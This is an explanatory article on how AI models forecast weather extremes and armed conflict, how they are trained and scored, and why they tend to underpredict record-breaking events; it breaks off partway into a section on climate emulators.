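# AI forecasting of climate hazards and armed conflict: how it fails and what human oversight changes

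## What are these forecasting systems, and what are they trained to do?

AI systems that forecast climate hazards and armed conflict use machine-learning models, which find statistical patterns in past data, to estimate the weather over the coming days or the number of people who will die in fighting over the coming months. Related models forecast hunger and displacement. European and American forecasting centres began running AI weather models in daily operations in 2025, alongside older models based on the laws of physics. Conflict researchers publish monthly forecasts of political violence. The best-known systems are VIEWS, from Uppsala and Oslo, and CAST, from the conflict-data organisation ACLED. Some aid agencies release aid money before a disaster arrives if a forecast passes an agreed threshold, called the trigger. They call this anticipatory action.

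These systems are narrow forecasting tools that take in numbers describing the recent past and produce numbers describing some later date. The models have no aims of their own, so "failure" here means that a forecast was wrong or that somebody misused it.

### Computing the weather, with and without physics

A physics-based model predicts the state of the atmosphere using equations for motion, heat and moisture. It divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at each point. The equations determine how fast each value is changing, based on the values around it. The model uses these rates to calculate the values a few minutes later, then repeats the process until it has a forecast for next week.

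This takes a supercomputer and an estimate of current conditions to start from. Weather stations, aircraft and satellites leave gaps and measure many things only indirectly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental body whose global forecasts many national services use. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that ECMWF fills the gaps by combining the latest observations with its own previous short-range forecast. Forecasters call the result the analysis, and the next forecast starts from it.

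ECMWF has also done the same thing for past decades, using the old observations and one fixed version of its model. This produces a reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather. The main one, ERA5, has a value for every variable at every grid point for every hour, including places where nobody was measuring anything. The values in those places come mostly from the physics-based model.

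An AI weather model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. It contains no equations of motion, and instead learns from past weather data how one state of the atmosphere follows another. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's model of that name, describes a design that several later systems share. The network takes in the current state of the global atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and estimates the state six hours ahead. It then uses that estimate as the new current state to estimate the state at hour twelve, and repeats the process until it has taken forty steps, which make a ten-day forecast.

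ECMWF's own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), works in the same six-hour steps. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how ECMWF trained it. In the first phase, the network used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022 to estimate conditions six hours ahead. The training program compared each estimate with ERA5 and changed the network's adjustable numbers to reduce the difference. It did this 260,000 times, using 16 examples each time. In the second phase, the network forecast from its own output, first one step ahead and eventually twelve (72 hours), because small errors that hardly matter after six hours can build up over three days. For this phase, ECMWF replaced ERA5 with its operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. Both phases together took about three days on a supercomputer. The trained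 model produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics chip.

A plain neural network has no physical equations built in, so it can predict negative rainfall, and earlier versions of AIFS did. They also sometimes predicted more convective rain (the kind that falls from showers and thunderstorms) than total rain, which is impossible because convective rain is part of the total. ECMWF's developers addressed both problems by adding a final layer to the network that sets any negative rainfall to zero and computes convective rain as a fraction of the total, between zero and one. They did not try to make the model conserve mass or energy.

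AIFS still depends on physics-based modelling for both its ERA5 training data and the analysis from which each day's forecast starts, so "AI versus physics" is a misleading way to describe the current operational systems. ECMWF is testing a prototype that needs neither. It learns directly from observations and builds its starting state by stepping through the latest 30 hours of them.

### From a table of past violence to a forecast

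Nobody has equations that describe how wars develop, so a conflict model starts from a table of data. Each row covers one country or one grid cell (a square of land about 55 kilometres across) in one month, and the columns describe that place in that month. Hegre (2023) lists the groups of columns that the VIEWS system uses. For countries, they cover the history of violence there and in neighbouring countries, political institutions, development indicators such as infant mortality, and the topics that dominate the news. For grid cells, they include terrain, natural resources, cities, borders, population, drought, the growing season and protests. The history of violence takes up many columns because the modellers enter deaths from last month and from earlier months, along with measures of how long ago and how far away the last fighting was.

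One more column holds the answer, which is what happened in that place some months later. In the forecasting competition that Hegre et al. (2025) describe, the answer is the "best" estimate of deaths in state-based conflict from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps one of the standard records of organised violence. Mittermaier (2026) notes in *The role of theory in conflict prediction* that researchers build such records by collecting individual events, mostly from news reports, and adding them up by month and place. Choosing the data sets and making them fit together is often most of the work.

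Training then identifies combinations of column values associated with later violence. A common method builds hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Were there more than ten deaths last month?", and combines their answers. To make a live forecast, the modellers enter the newest rows, whose answer column is still empty.

Most places are at peace in most months, so most of the death counts the models are trained to predict are zero. This causes problems for methods suited to a smoother spread of values. One method in Hegre's presentation estimates the probability $p$ that there will be any deaths, separately estimates the number of deaths if there are any, and multiplies the two to get the forecast. With invented figures, a 20% chance of fighting that would kill 50 people gives a forecast of 10 deaths. Ten is a sensible average but an unlikely outcome, because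 the most likely number of deaths is zero and the alternative is about 50.

Conflict models produce one of three kinds of output. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2022), part of the UN's humanitarian office OCHA, illustrates them with an example forecast, made in December 2021, of state-based violence in Mali in February 2022. The month counts as one of conflict if 25 or more people die. A yes/no model (a classification) would return "there will be conflict", a risk model "a 75 percent probability of conflict", and a count model "33 fatalities".

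A yes/no answer usually comes from a probability. Someone picks a cut-off, say 50%, and everything above it becomes a yes, so 51% and 75% both become "there will be conflict". A count needs no cut-off and, unlike a yes/no answer, separates a month with 30 deaths from one with 3,000. For this reason, the third version of VIEWS added expected deaths to its conflict/no-conflict forecasts, according to its technical report, ViEWS (2022) (the older spelling of the name). The Peace Research Institute Oslo, in PRIO (2025), published VIEWS forecasts for the whole of 2026, including 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan.

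### What "optimising for a goal" means

People often say that a model "optimises for" something. In these systems the phrase has an exact meaning. Training makes one number, the loss function, as small as possible. For AIFS in its basic version that number is a weighted mean squared error, which in outline looks like this:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded value of one variable at one grid point, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's estimate of it, and $w_i$ is a weight that the developers set. At ECMWF the weights shrink with height. An error at the 500-hectopascal level, about five and a half kilometres up, counts half as much as one near the ground, and no level counts for less than a fifth. Each variable also has a scaling factor, and Moldovan and colleagues tuned most of these by trial so that the main variables would contribute about equally.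 These figures reflect the developers' judgements about which errors matter, and they affect what the model learns.

Training a model to minimise squared error pushes its forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will drop either 100 millimetres of rain on a town or none, with even odds. A forecast of 100 is exactly right half the time and out by 100 the other half, so its average squared error is 5,000. A forecast of 50 is always out by 50, so its average squared error is only 2,500, even though 50 millimetres will not fall. Models trained this way tend to produce blurrier forecasts for later days, as uncertainty grows, which matters a good deal for record-breaking weather.

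A different loss function gives a different model. ECMWF trained one version of AIFS to produce an ensemble, a set of many possible forecasts for the same day, using a loss that scores the whole spread of forecasts against what happened (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). Under such a loss, a mixture of dry and very wet forecasts can score better than a set in which every forecast is 50 millimetres.

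Any loss function must compare the forecast with a measurable quantity. When that quantity stands in for what users care about, it is called a proxy target. Users of weather forecasts care about flooded streets and heat deaths, but the model is trained to predict temperature, wind, pressure and rain at points on a grid. The loss does not account for population, so an error of one degree over the empty Southern Ocean adds as much to it as the same error over an equal area of Delhi. The *GraphCast* paper notes that its model was not trained specifically for severe events.

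The gap is wider for conflict. An aid agency wants to know how many people will need food, shelter or medical care, but the model predicts the number of battle deaths that somebody reported and a researcher then coded. According to the OCHA centre's review, one cannot readily derive humanitarian impact from these forecasts, some of which count a single death in a month as conflict. A siege that starves a city but kills few people in combat would barely raise the count of battle deaths that the model is trained to predict.

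So the model is never directly given a goal such as "prevent deaths", or the actions that might serve it. The table has no column for the convoy that an agency could send next month. If a mediator prevents a massacre that the model forecast, the loss function counts the forecast as an error like any other. People decide what to do about a forecast of 33 fatalities, either directly or through a rule they wrote beforehand.

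### Scoring a forecast

Four terms are enough to follow most arguments about whether a forecast is good. The table shows invented forecasts for ten districts, with a warning wherever the forecast probability of conflict is 50% or more.

| Districts | Conflict last month? | Forecast probability | Warning? | Conflict this month? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | yes | 80% | yes | yes |
| E | no | 80% | yes | no |
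| F | no | 20% | no | yes |
| G, H, I, J | no | 20% | no | no |

Precision is the share of warnings that prove right. The model warned of five conflicts and four happened, so its precision is 80%. Recall is the share of events that the model warned of. There were five conflicts and the model warned of four, so its recall is also 80%. Raising one usually lowers the other. With the cut-off lowered to 10%, all ten districts get a warning, so recall rises to 100% and precision drops to 50%.

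Calibration is how closely the forecast probabilities match how often the events then happen. Of the five districts at 80%, four saw conflict, and of the five at 20%, one did, so these forecasts are perfectly calibrated. With so few cases, that could easily be luck, and a real test needs hundreds. Good calibration alone is of little use. A forecaster who gave every district 50% would also be perfectly calibrated here, since half of them saw conflict, but would not have identified which districts were at greater risk. The OCHA centre's review notes that a model can be well calibrated and still separate conflict from peace poorly, or the reverse.

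A baseline is a simple forecast that a model must beat to be worth using. In conflict forecasting, the usual baseline is "no change from last month". Here it would correctly warn of fighting in districts A, B, C and D, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%, which beats the model. Both missed district F, the only place where fighting was new and so where a warning would have been most useful. New fighting is called an onset if the place had been peaceful for some defined period. Weather forecasters also use baselines, such as the average for the time of year, and the obvious baseline for a new AI model is the physics-based model already in use.

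### Who uses the forecasts, and who oversees them

ECMWF announced that it upgraded its physics-based and AI weather models together in May 2026. The US National Weather Service has a global AI model, an AI ensemble and a hybrid that combines AI with its traditional model, according to FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction*. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025 and in 2026 added Google DeepMind's to some of the blended forecasts its specialists consult. Britain's Met Office, which is more cautious, still bases its public warnings on the physics-based model, and its scientists are testing Google's WeatherNext 3 experimentally.

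The UN system is the largest user among aid agencies. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data science* page reports that the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund has released over $100 million since 2020 based on triggers that OCHA helped design. When the centre reviewed conflict prediction in 2022, those triggers covered climate hazards and disease outbreaks but not war. Conflict forecasts go mainly to foreign ministries, UN bodies and researchers, who use them alongside other sources. The British foreign ministry partly funded the work on VIEWS.

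"Human oversight" of such systems can mean three different jobs. Direction means deciding what the model is for by choosing its target, its loss function and the threshold for a warning. Validation means testing the model before anyone relies on it. Review means checking its output day by day, with the power to overrule it.

In a weather service, the developers make most of the decisions about what a model forecasts. ECMWF's team chose new variables for AIFS based on users' needs and the available data. They added wind at 100 metres and sunlight at the surface for the renewable-energy industry, and soil moisture for drought forecasting. ECMWF also validates the model. AIFS ran four times a day as a public trial from October 2023 before becoming operational in February 2025, but ECMWF had to replace that version in August 2025 to correct a fault in its rainfall forecasts. Testers caught a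 problem with the next version in time. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that a coming upgrade to the physics-based system would change the analyses from which AIFS starts, and that the existing AI model performed worse with the new analyses. ECMWF retrained the model on samples of them before launch.

The forecasters on shift review the models' output. The Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* describes meteorologists who interpret the output, settle disagreements between models and issue the warnings. At the Hurricane Center, specialists decide which models best capture a given storm and blend them. Dan Brown, who heads operations there, said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that they do this because a single model's track can swing wildly from one run to the next. Both organisations are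 describing their own staff, but one can measure whether the forecasters' changes improve the forecasts.

An aid agency seldom builds the weather model it uses, so it directs the system by choosing the hazard, the place and the threshold. At OCHA, the data centre makes these choices with the relevant country offices. It also uses peer review to validate the models that partners submit. Aid agencies differ most from weather services in how they review forecasts. A trigger is meant to settle the decision beforehand, so that nobody has to argue about it as the hazard approaches. Once the forecast crosses the threshold, staff mainly have to confirm that it has.

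## How good are AI weather forecasts, and why do they underpredict records?

An aid agency usually sets its trigger at a value that is rare for the location, so it needs good forecasts of extremes. The scores that made AI weather models famous hardly measure how well the models forecast extremes, because they average the error over the whole globe and every day of the test, and most places have ordinary weather on most days.

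### Average scores and ordinary extremes

AI models now lead on such averages. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies that compare the two kinds of model, notes that GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 targets. Each target is one variable at one height, a given number of days ahead. GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model that produces an ensemble, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. A more recent comparison, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), covers surface temperature over land in 2022. In it, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than the ECMWF ensemble three days ahead, on a measure that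 compares the whole spread of forecasts with what happened.

ECMWF and the US National Weather Service already run AI models every day, alongside their physics-based ones.

AI models also do fairly well on ordinary extremes, such as a day in the hottest 5% for the time of year, because their training data contain many examples. In Messori and colleagues' review, they mostly beat physics-based models on temperature extremes and the tracks of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). Results for heavy rain are mixed, and physics-based models usually predict storm strength better. In one comparison, GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather beat HRES on temperature extremes in the tropics but not at higher latitudes, and their performance relative to HRES worsened beyond five to seven days.

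Which model is more useful can also depend on what it costs to act on a warning. The review cites an analysis by Olivetti and others that compared ECMWF's AIFS with HRES for extreme temperature and wind. HRES predicted more of the extremes, so it was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the losses. AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive, because it gave fewer false alarms.

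AI models outperform physics-based models less reliably in unusual weather. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall, but not on rare tracks with sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Results were more mixed for a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, when temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. Schumacher and others, whose work the review describes, suspect that the AI models had simply learned how fast such fronts typically move.

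### The test on records

Single cases like these are hard to generalise from. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead tested forecasts of every record they could find in two years of data. They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017, the period on which developers had trained most of the models. Anything beyond those values in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. A mild January day could therefore be a heat record if no January day in that cell had been as warm during the earlier period.

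For 2020 this produced 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are not independent, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells and on several days. HRES still performed best when the test was repeated with only the largest record in each cell each month.

The researchers compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, a model from Fudan University in Shanghai. Over all days in 2020, all three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly every forecast range, and GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller temperature errors at most ranges. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every range, and the gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days. Results for 2018 followed the same pattern.

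The AI models mostly forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. As the margin grew, HRES also forecast heat and wind records too low, but only slightly and by much less than the AI models. Its error on cold records hardly changed.

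The AI models also predicted too few records, so their recall was low. The researchers tried a correction similar to adding a few degrees to every forecast. They raised or lowered each model's forecasts by a common number of standard deviations and plotted the resulting precision and recall. HRES still had better precision than GraphCast at any given recall.

The AI models may also share their errors. Zhang and colleagues marked each model's forecasts as "record" or "no record" and found that the marks correlated positively between all the AI models. They conclude that the models tend to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because any two forecasts with some skill will agree on many of the records that do occur. If the conclusion is right, though, three AI models that all forecast no record give a forecaster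 much less reassurance than three independent forecasts would.

The GraphCast version that made the 2020 forecasts had trained on data up to 2019, so some of those "records" may have been within its training range, which should have helped it. The researchers also scored each model against its own reference, which is standard in the field but a more contentious choice. They used ERA5 for the AI models and ECMWF's operational analysis, from which HRES starts, for HRES. When they compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the operational analysis for all of them, HRES again performed better.

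### Averaging: the best single guess is rarely a record

Zhang and colleagues attribute the AI models' errors to a "structural extrapolation problem", meaning that the models are unreliable beyond their training data. Training on squared error also pushes forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes, which would make the models underpredict records even if they could extrapolate.

Suppose that tomorrow has a 70% chance of reaching 38°C and a 30% chance of reaching 46°C, and that the local record is 43°C. For a forecast $f$ and an uncertain outcome $Y$, the expected squared error is

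$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-Y)^2\right]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\left(f-\mathbb{E}[Y]\right)^2$$

The variance does not depend on the forecast. The other term is zero when the forecast equals the average outcome, which here is 0.7 × 38 + 0.3 × 46 = 40.4°C. So a model trained on squared error will forecast 40.4°C, which is neither possible outcome and does not show the 30% chance of a record. Some developers train on the average absolute error instead, which is minimized by forecasting the median. The median here is 38°C, so their models would underpredict this record by even more.

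On days that reach 46°C, the forecast of 40.4°C is 5.6 degrees too low. If the hotter outcome were 48°C with the same odds, the forecast would be 41°C and the shortfall 7 degrees. The shortfall grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast is the best possible by the developers' chosen measure. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives a general derivation of this result. A bias that grows with the margin is therefore not enough to show that a model cannot extrapolate.

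A single physics-based forecast follows one possible course of the weather rather than an average of many, so in this example it would sometimes give 38°C and sometimes 46°C. Over many such days it would predict about the right number of records, while the averaging model would predict none. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found when they counted records.

Averaging does not explain why HRES also had smaller errors. Suppose HRES forecast 46°C on three days in ten, regardless of whether the day turned out hot. On the hot days, it would be exactly right 30% of the time and 8 degrees too low the other 70%. On average it would be 5.6 degrees too low, the same as the averaging model, but its root mean square error would be worse (6.7 degrees against 5.6) because its misses are large. HRES did better than the AI models on real records, so something else must have helped it. It may have forecast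 those particular days more accurately, it may forecast too much heat in general, or its reference may have favoured it.

### Extrapolation: storms missing from the training data

Training also doesn't determine what a network should predict far outside the range of its training data, so two networks that agree on every ordinary storm could give quite different forecasts for a storm twice as strong. The equations in a physics-based model apply to record-breaking weather in the same way as to ordinary weather.

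Poor extrapolation and averaging both make forecasts too mild, so their effects are hard to separate using real record-breaking events. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) separated them by experiment. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it does not appear in the historical record. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia that takes relatively little compute to train, on different selections of ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

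The researchers trained one version of the model on all the data. For another, they removed every sample in which the air pressure at sea level anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this roughly meant removing every cyclone of Category 3 or above on the five-point hurricane scale. It also removed a quarter of the data, which might by itself make the model worse, so the researchers trained a control version without a random quarter of the data but with all the strong storms left in. They trained each version five times from different random starting values.

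They then tested the versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that were equivalent to Category 5 in ERA5, with a central pressure below 970 hectopascals. The full version and the control both forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. In the version trained without strong storms, cyclones almost stopped strengthening near the edge of the training data, and their central pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the researchers started this version from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full version and the control reached Category 5 strength, but none from the version without strong storms did.

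All three versions used the same loss function, so averaging cannot explain the difference between them. They scored about equally well on global weather and weaker cyclones, and the version trained without strong storms predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms as well as the full version did. A weather service that checked only those scores would have had no reason to suspect that this version would forecast a Category 5 hurricane as a Category 3.

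Training on strong storms from other oceans helped. Sun and colleagues trained a further version without strong cyclones in the western Pacific but with those elsewhere. It forecast that many of the western Pacific's Category 5 storms would reach full strength, and for 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Training on storms outside the tropics did not help, although many of them have equally low pressure. Those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and the relationship between wind and pressure differs between the two types.

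The experiment covers only one fairly old model and one kind of extreme. The researchers expect other AI models to behave similarly because they are trained in much the same way, but they did not test this, and newer models are much more expensive to retrain.

### Dubai, April 2024

The rain that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024 is the most prominent apparent counterexample to the claim that AI models underpredict records. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 millimetres at Dubai Airport, a year and a half's worth, and 259.5 millimetres at the wettest station in the country. In ERA5, which smooths out local peaks, the area around the city received 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a previous high of 33 millimetres there in the models' training data.

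GraphCast forecast 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 millimetres eight days ahead, both well above the old maximum. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) investigated how it did so and found that this much rain was unprecedented only for Dubai. The training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, at similar latitudes elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They call learning from such distant examples "translocation".

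To test the idea, they trained GraphCast further on data altered so that storms of this type outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 millimetres in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai itself unchanged. GraphCast's forecast fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, but it should have stayed about the same if the model had been extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai. The altered model still forecast the right winds and pressure patterns, and its global scores hardly changed. So GraphCast's success in Dubai is evidence that it can apply what it learned in one place to another, which is compatible with FourCastNet's failure on unseen hurricanes. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly well.

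The same study found that GraphCast underpredicted heavy rain even within its training range. The researchers picked five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type between 2020 and 2023, which brought around 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included a storm with 126 millimetres, so none of the five required extrapolation, but its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres. Such heavy rain is hard to learn because there are few examples, but the researchers also blame smoothing. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, and squared error penalises a sharp rain band in slightly the wrong place twice, once where the model put the rain and once where it fell. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai also suggest smoothing. They peaked at only about 25 millimetres five days ahead but 44 millimetres one day ahead. The storm was just as far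 outside the local data in both cases, but one day ahead there was much less uncertainty to smooth over.

### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested only models that give a single forecast, and they used 2018 and 2020 because the public archive had GraphCast forecasts for no other years. Their test therefore leaves out GenCast, WeatherNext 2, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and ECMWF's AIFS, among others. Several of these produce ensembles. GenCast starts from random noise, refines it into one possible state of the weather, and repeats this with different noise. WeatherNext 2 adds random variations inside the network, and its developers trained it on a score for the whole spread of forecasts. An ensemble can show a range of possible temperatures instead of only 40.4°C. If 15 of its 50 members reach 46°C, it gives a 30% chance of a record.

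Zhang and colleagues expected ensembles to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data. In October 2026, two research groups published test results that go against this expectation, at least for temperature.

Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of 2022 heat records over land, made up to five days ahead. They counted a record as missed if it was hotter than every member of the ensemble. The physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, while WeatherNext 2 missed 9–17% and GenCast 11–21%. The AI ensembles' probabilities were also better. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for records (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened) were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's.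 In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

These results depend a good deal on the reference dataset. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, on which Google had also fine-tuned both AI models. That analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles no longer had a consistent advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

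Thermometers are a more independent check, although both references incorporate their readings. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. This is probably the strongest evidence that the AI ensembles are better at forecasting record heat. The AI ensembles still missed about half of the station records, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

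Wessel's group defined records relative to 1979–2017, but Google trained this version of WeatherNext 2 on data up to 2021, so some of the 2022 records may not have exceeded the extremes in its training data. The other group, Van Velthoven and colleagues, addressed this by counting only weather beyond anything in 1979–2021. They tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, on heat, cold and wind over land. Their main score counts errors only in the part of the forecast beyond the old record, but it does so on every day, so it also penalizes false alarms.

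With ERA5 as the reference, all four AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on temperature two days ahead, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Ten days ahead, their advantage fell to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the four were 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. For the most extreme winds ten days ahead, only one of the four was better.

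About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from days when no record occurred, because it assigned lower probabilities to records that did not happen. On days when records fell, its forecasts as a whole were 3% worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. Fewer false alarms benefit people who depend on warnings, but a better score of this kind does not mean that a model predicted more of the records that occurred. For cold, some of the AI ensembles did substantially improve forecasts of the most extreme records that occurred.

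Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the single-forecast models for 2020. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead when ERA5 was the reference for all of them, but HRES was best when the operational analysis was the reference. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. Zhang's ranking therefore looks fairly reliable for wind but not for temperature.

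AI models also tend to underpredict the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But early in the forecasts, the strongest winds in FGN and GenCast were clearly too weak, while those in the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The training data may be part of the cause. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the storms in both AI models resembled those in ERA5 even after Google fine-tuned the models on the stronger storms in the operational analysis.

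None of these studies tested ECMWF's AIFS ensemble. They also don't refute the hurricane experiment, because a local record in 2022 may have had a close match elsewhere in the training data, as the Dubai storm did. It is still unknown whether an AI ensemble can forecast an event stronger than any of its kind anywhere in the training data.

### Adding extremes, or adding physics

Ensembles deal with averaging but do not supply the missing examples. Developers can give rare events more weight in the loss function, but as Sun and colleagues point out, this does not help with events that are absent from the data. Developers could instead use a physics-based climate model to simulate many plausible storms and heatwaves that have not happened, and add these to the training data.

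Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made such storms another way, using a weather model to search for small changes to a real hurricane's starting conditions that would lead to a far worse outcome. Starting from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, they produced a storm that turned west into the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. The hurricane experiment suggests that training on such storms could help, since FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms much better when its training data included strong storms, though those storms were real rather than simulated. Messori and colleagues describe training on simulations of warmer climates as largely untested.

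Researchers have also proposed making AI models obey physical laws. The hurricane experiment suggests that this might make forecasts more realistic without making them better at unseen storms. In a real cyclone, the winds above the surface layer are in balance with the pressure around the centre. FourCastNet broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and did so about as badly whether or not its training data included strong storms.

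Hybrid systems, which add machine learning or statistics to a physics-based model, have the best results so far. The simplest kind corrects the model's output using its past errors. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble, the share of heat records it missed fell from 39–45% to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. But the corrected ensemble overpredicted records, which occurred only 72% as often as it forecast. In ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition for forecasts several weeks ahead, a hybrid that used machine learning to correct both ECMWF's physics-based model and AIFS beat six operational centres and AIFS itself.

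Other hybrids run an AI model and a physics-based model together. Canadian researchers continually adjusted the large-scale weather patterns in their physics-based model towards GraphCast's forecast and left the model to compute the finer detail, which improved its forecasts. Chinese researchers did the same with FuXi and their national model. The combination kept FuXi's skill at cyclone tracks and the physics-based model's skill at the strength of cyclones and rain. In another test, a regional physics-based model forecast where 400 millimetres of rain would fall during the July 2023 floods in northern China. Its forecasts were useful up to 3 days ahead when it took the surrounding weather from the main US model, and up to 8.5 days ahead when it used Pangu-Weather instead. Messori and colleagues, who collected these results, want independent tests across more regions and kinds of event. Hybrids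 also need someone to keep paying for the physics-based model, and Zhang and colleagues recommend funding both kinds of model.

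## Can AI project a warmer climate or measure emissions reliably?

Researchers can't check a projection for 2090 within days, as they can a weather forecast, so they test AI climate models against physics-based simulations of the future or against past decades left out of the training data. AI tools also estimate today's emissions and screen materials that might remove carbon dioxide from the air. Those results are easier to check if someone has better data or is willing to repeat the calculations.

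### Emulators and the straight-line method

Simulating a single emissions path with a full physics-based climate model can take weeks on a supercomputer. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues estimate in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) that five runs of one path would cost about $325,000 at cloud-computing prices. Modelling centres therefore simulate only a few paths. Other paths can be explored with a climate emulator, a much cheaper model fitted to the physics-based model's output. It takes in emissions and produces maps of temperature and rainfall. At best, it reproduces the physics-based model's results, including their errors.

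ClimateBench, a popular test for emulators, uses simulations from the Norwegian climate model NorESM2. The inputs are the total carbon dioxide emitted so far, methane emissions, and maps of sulphur dioxide and soot emissions. Developers train their emulators on 753 simulated years, which cover the past and three future paths with low, high and very high emissions. The emulators then predict the climate of 2080–2100 on a medium path. Since that path lies between others in the training data, the test doesn't require much extrapolation.

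Deep neural networks were widely cited as the best performers on ClimateBench until Lütjens and colleagues tried linear pattern scaling, a method that dates from 1990. It consists of two straight-line fits:

$$\hat{T}_t = a\,x_t + b, \qquad \hat{y}_{i,t} = w_i\,\hat{T}_t + c_i$$

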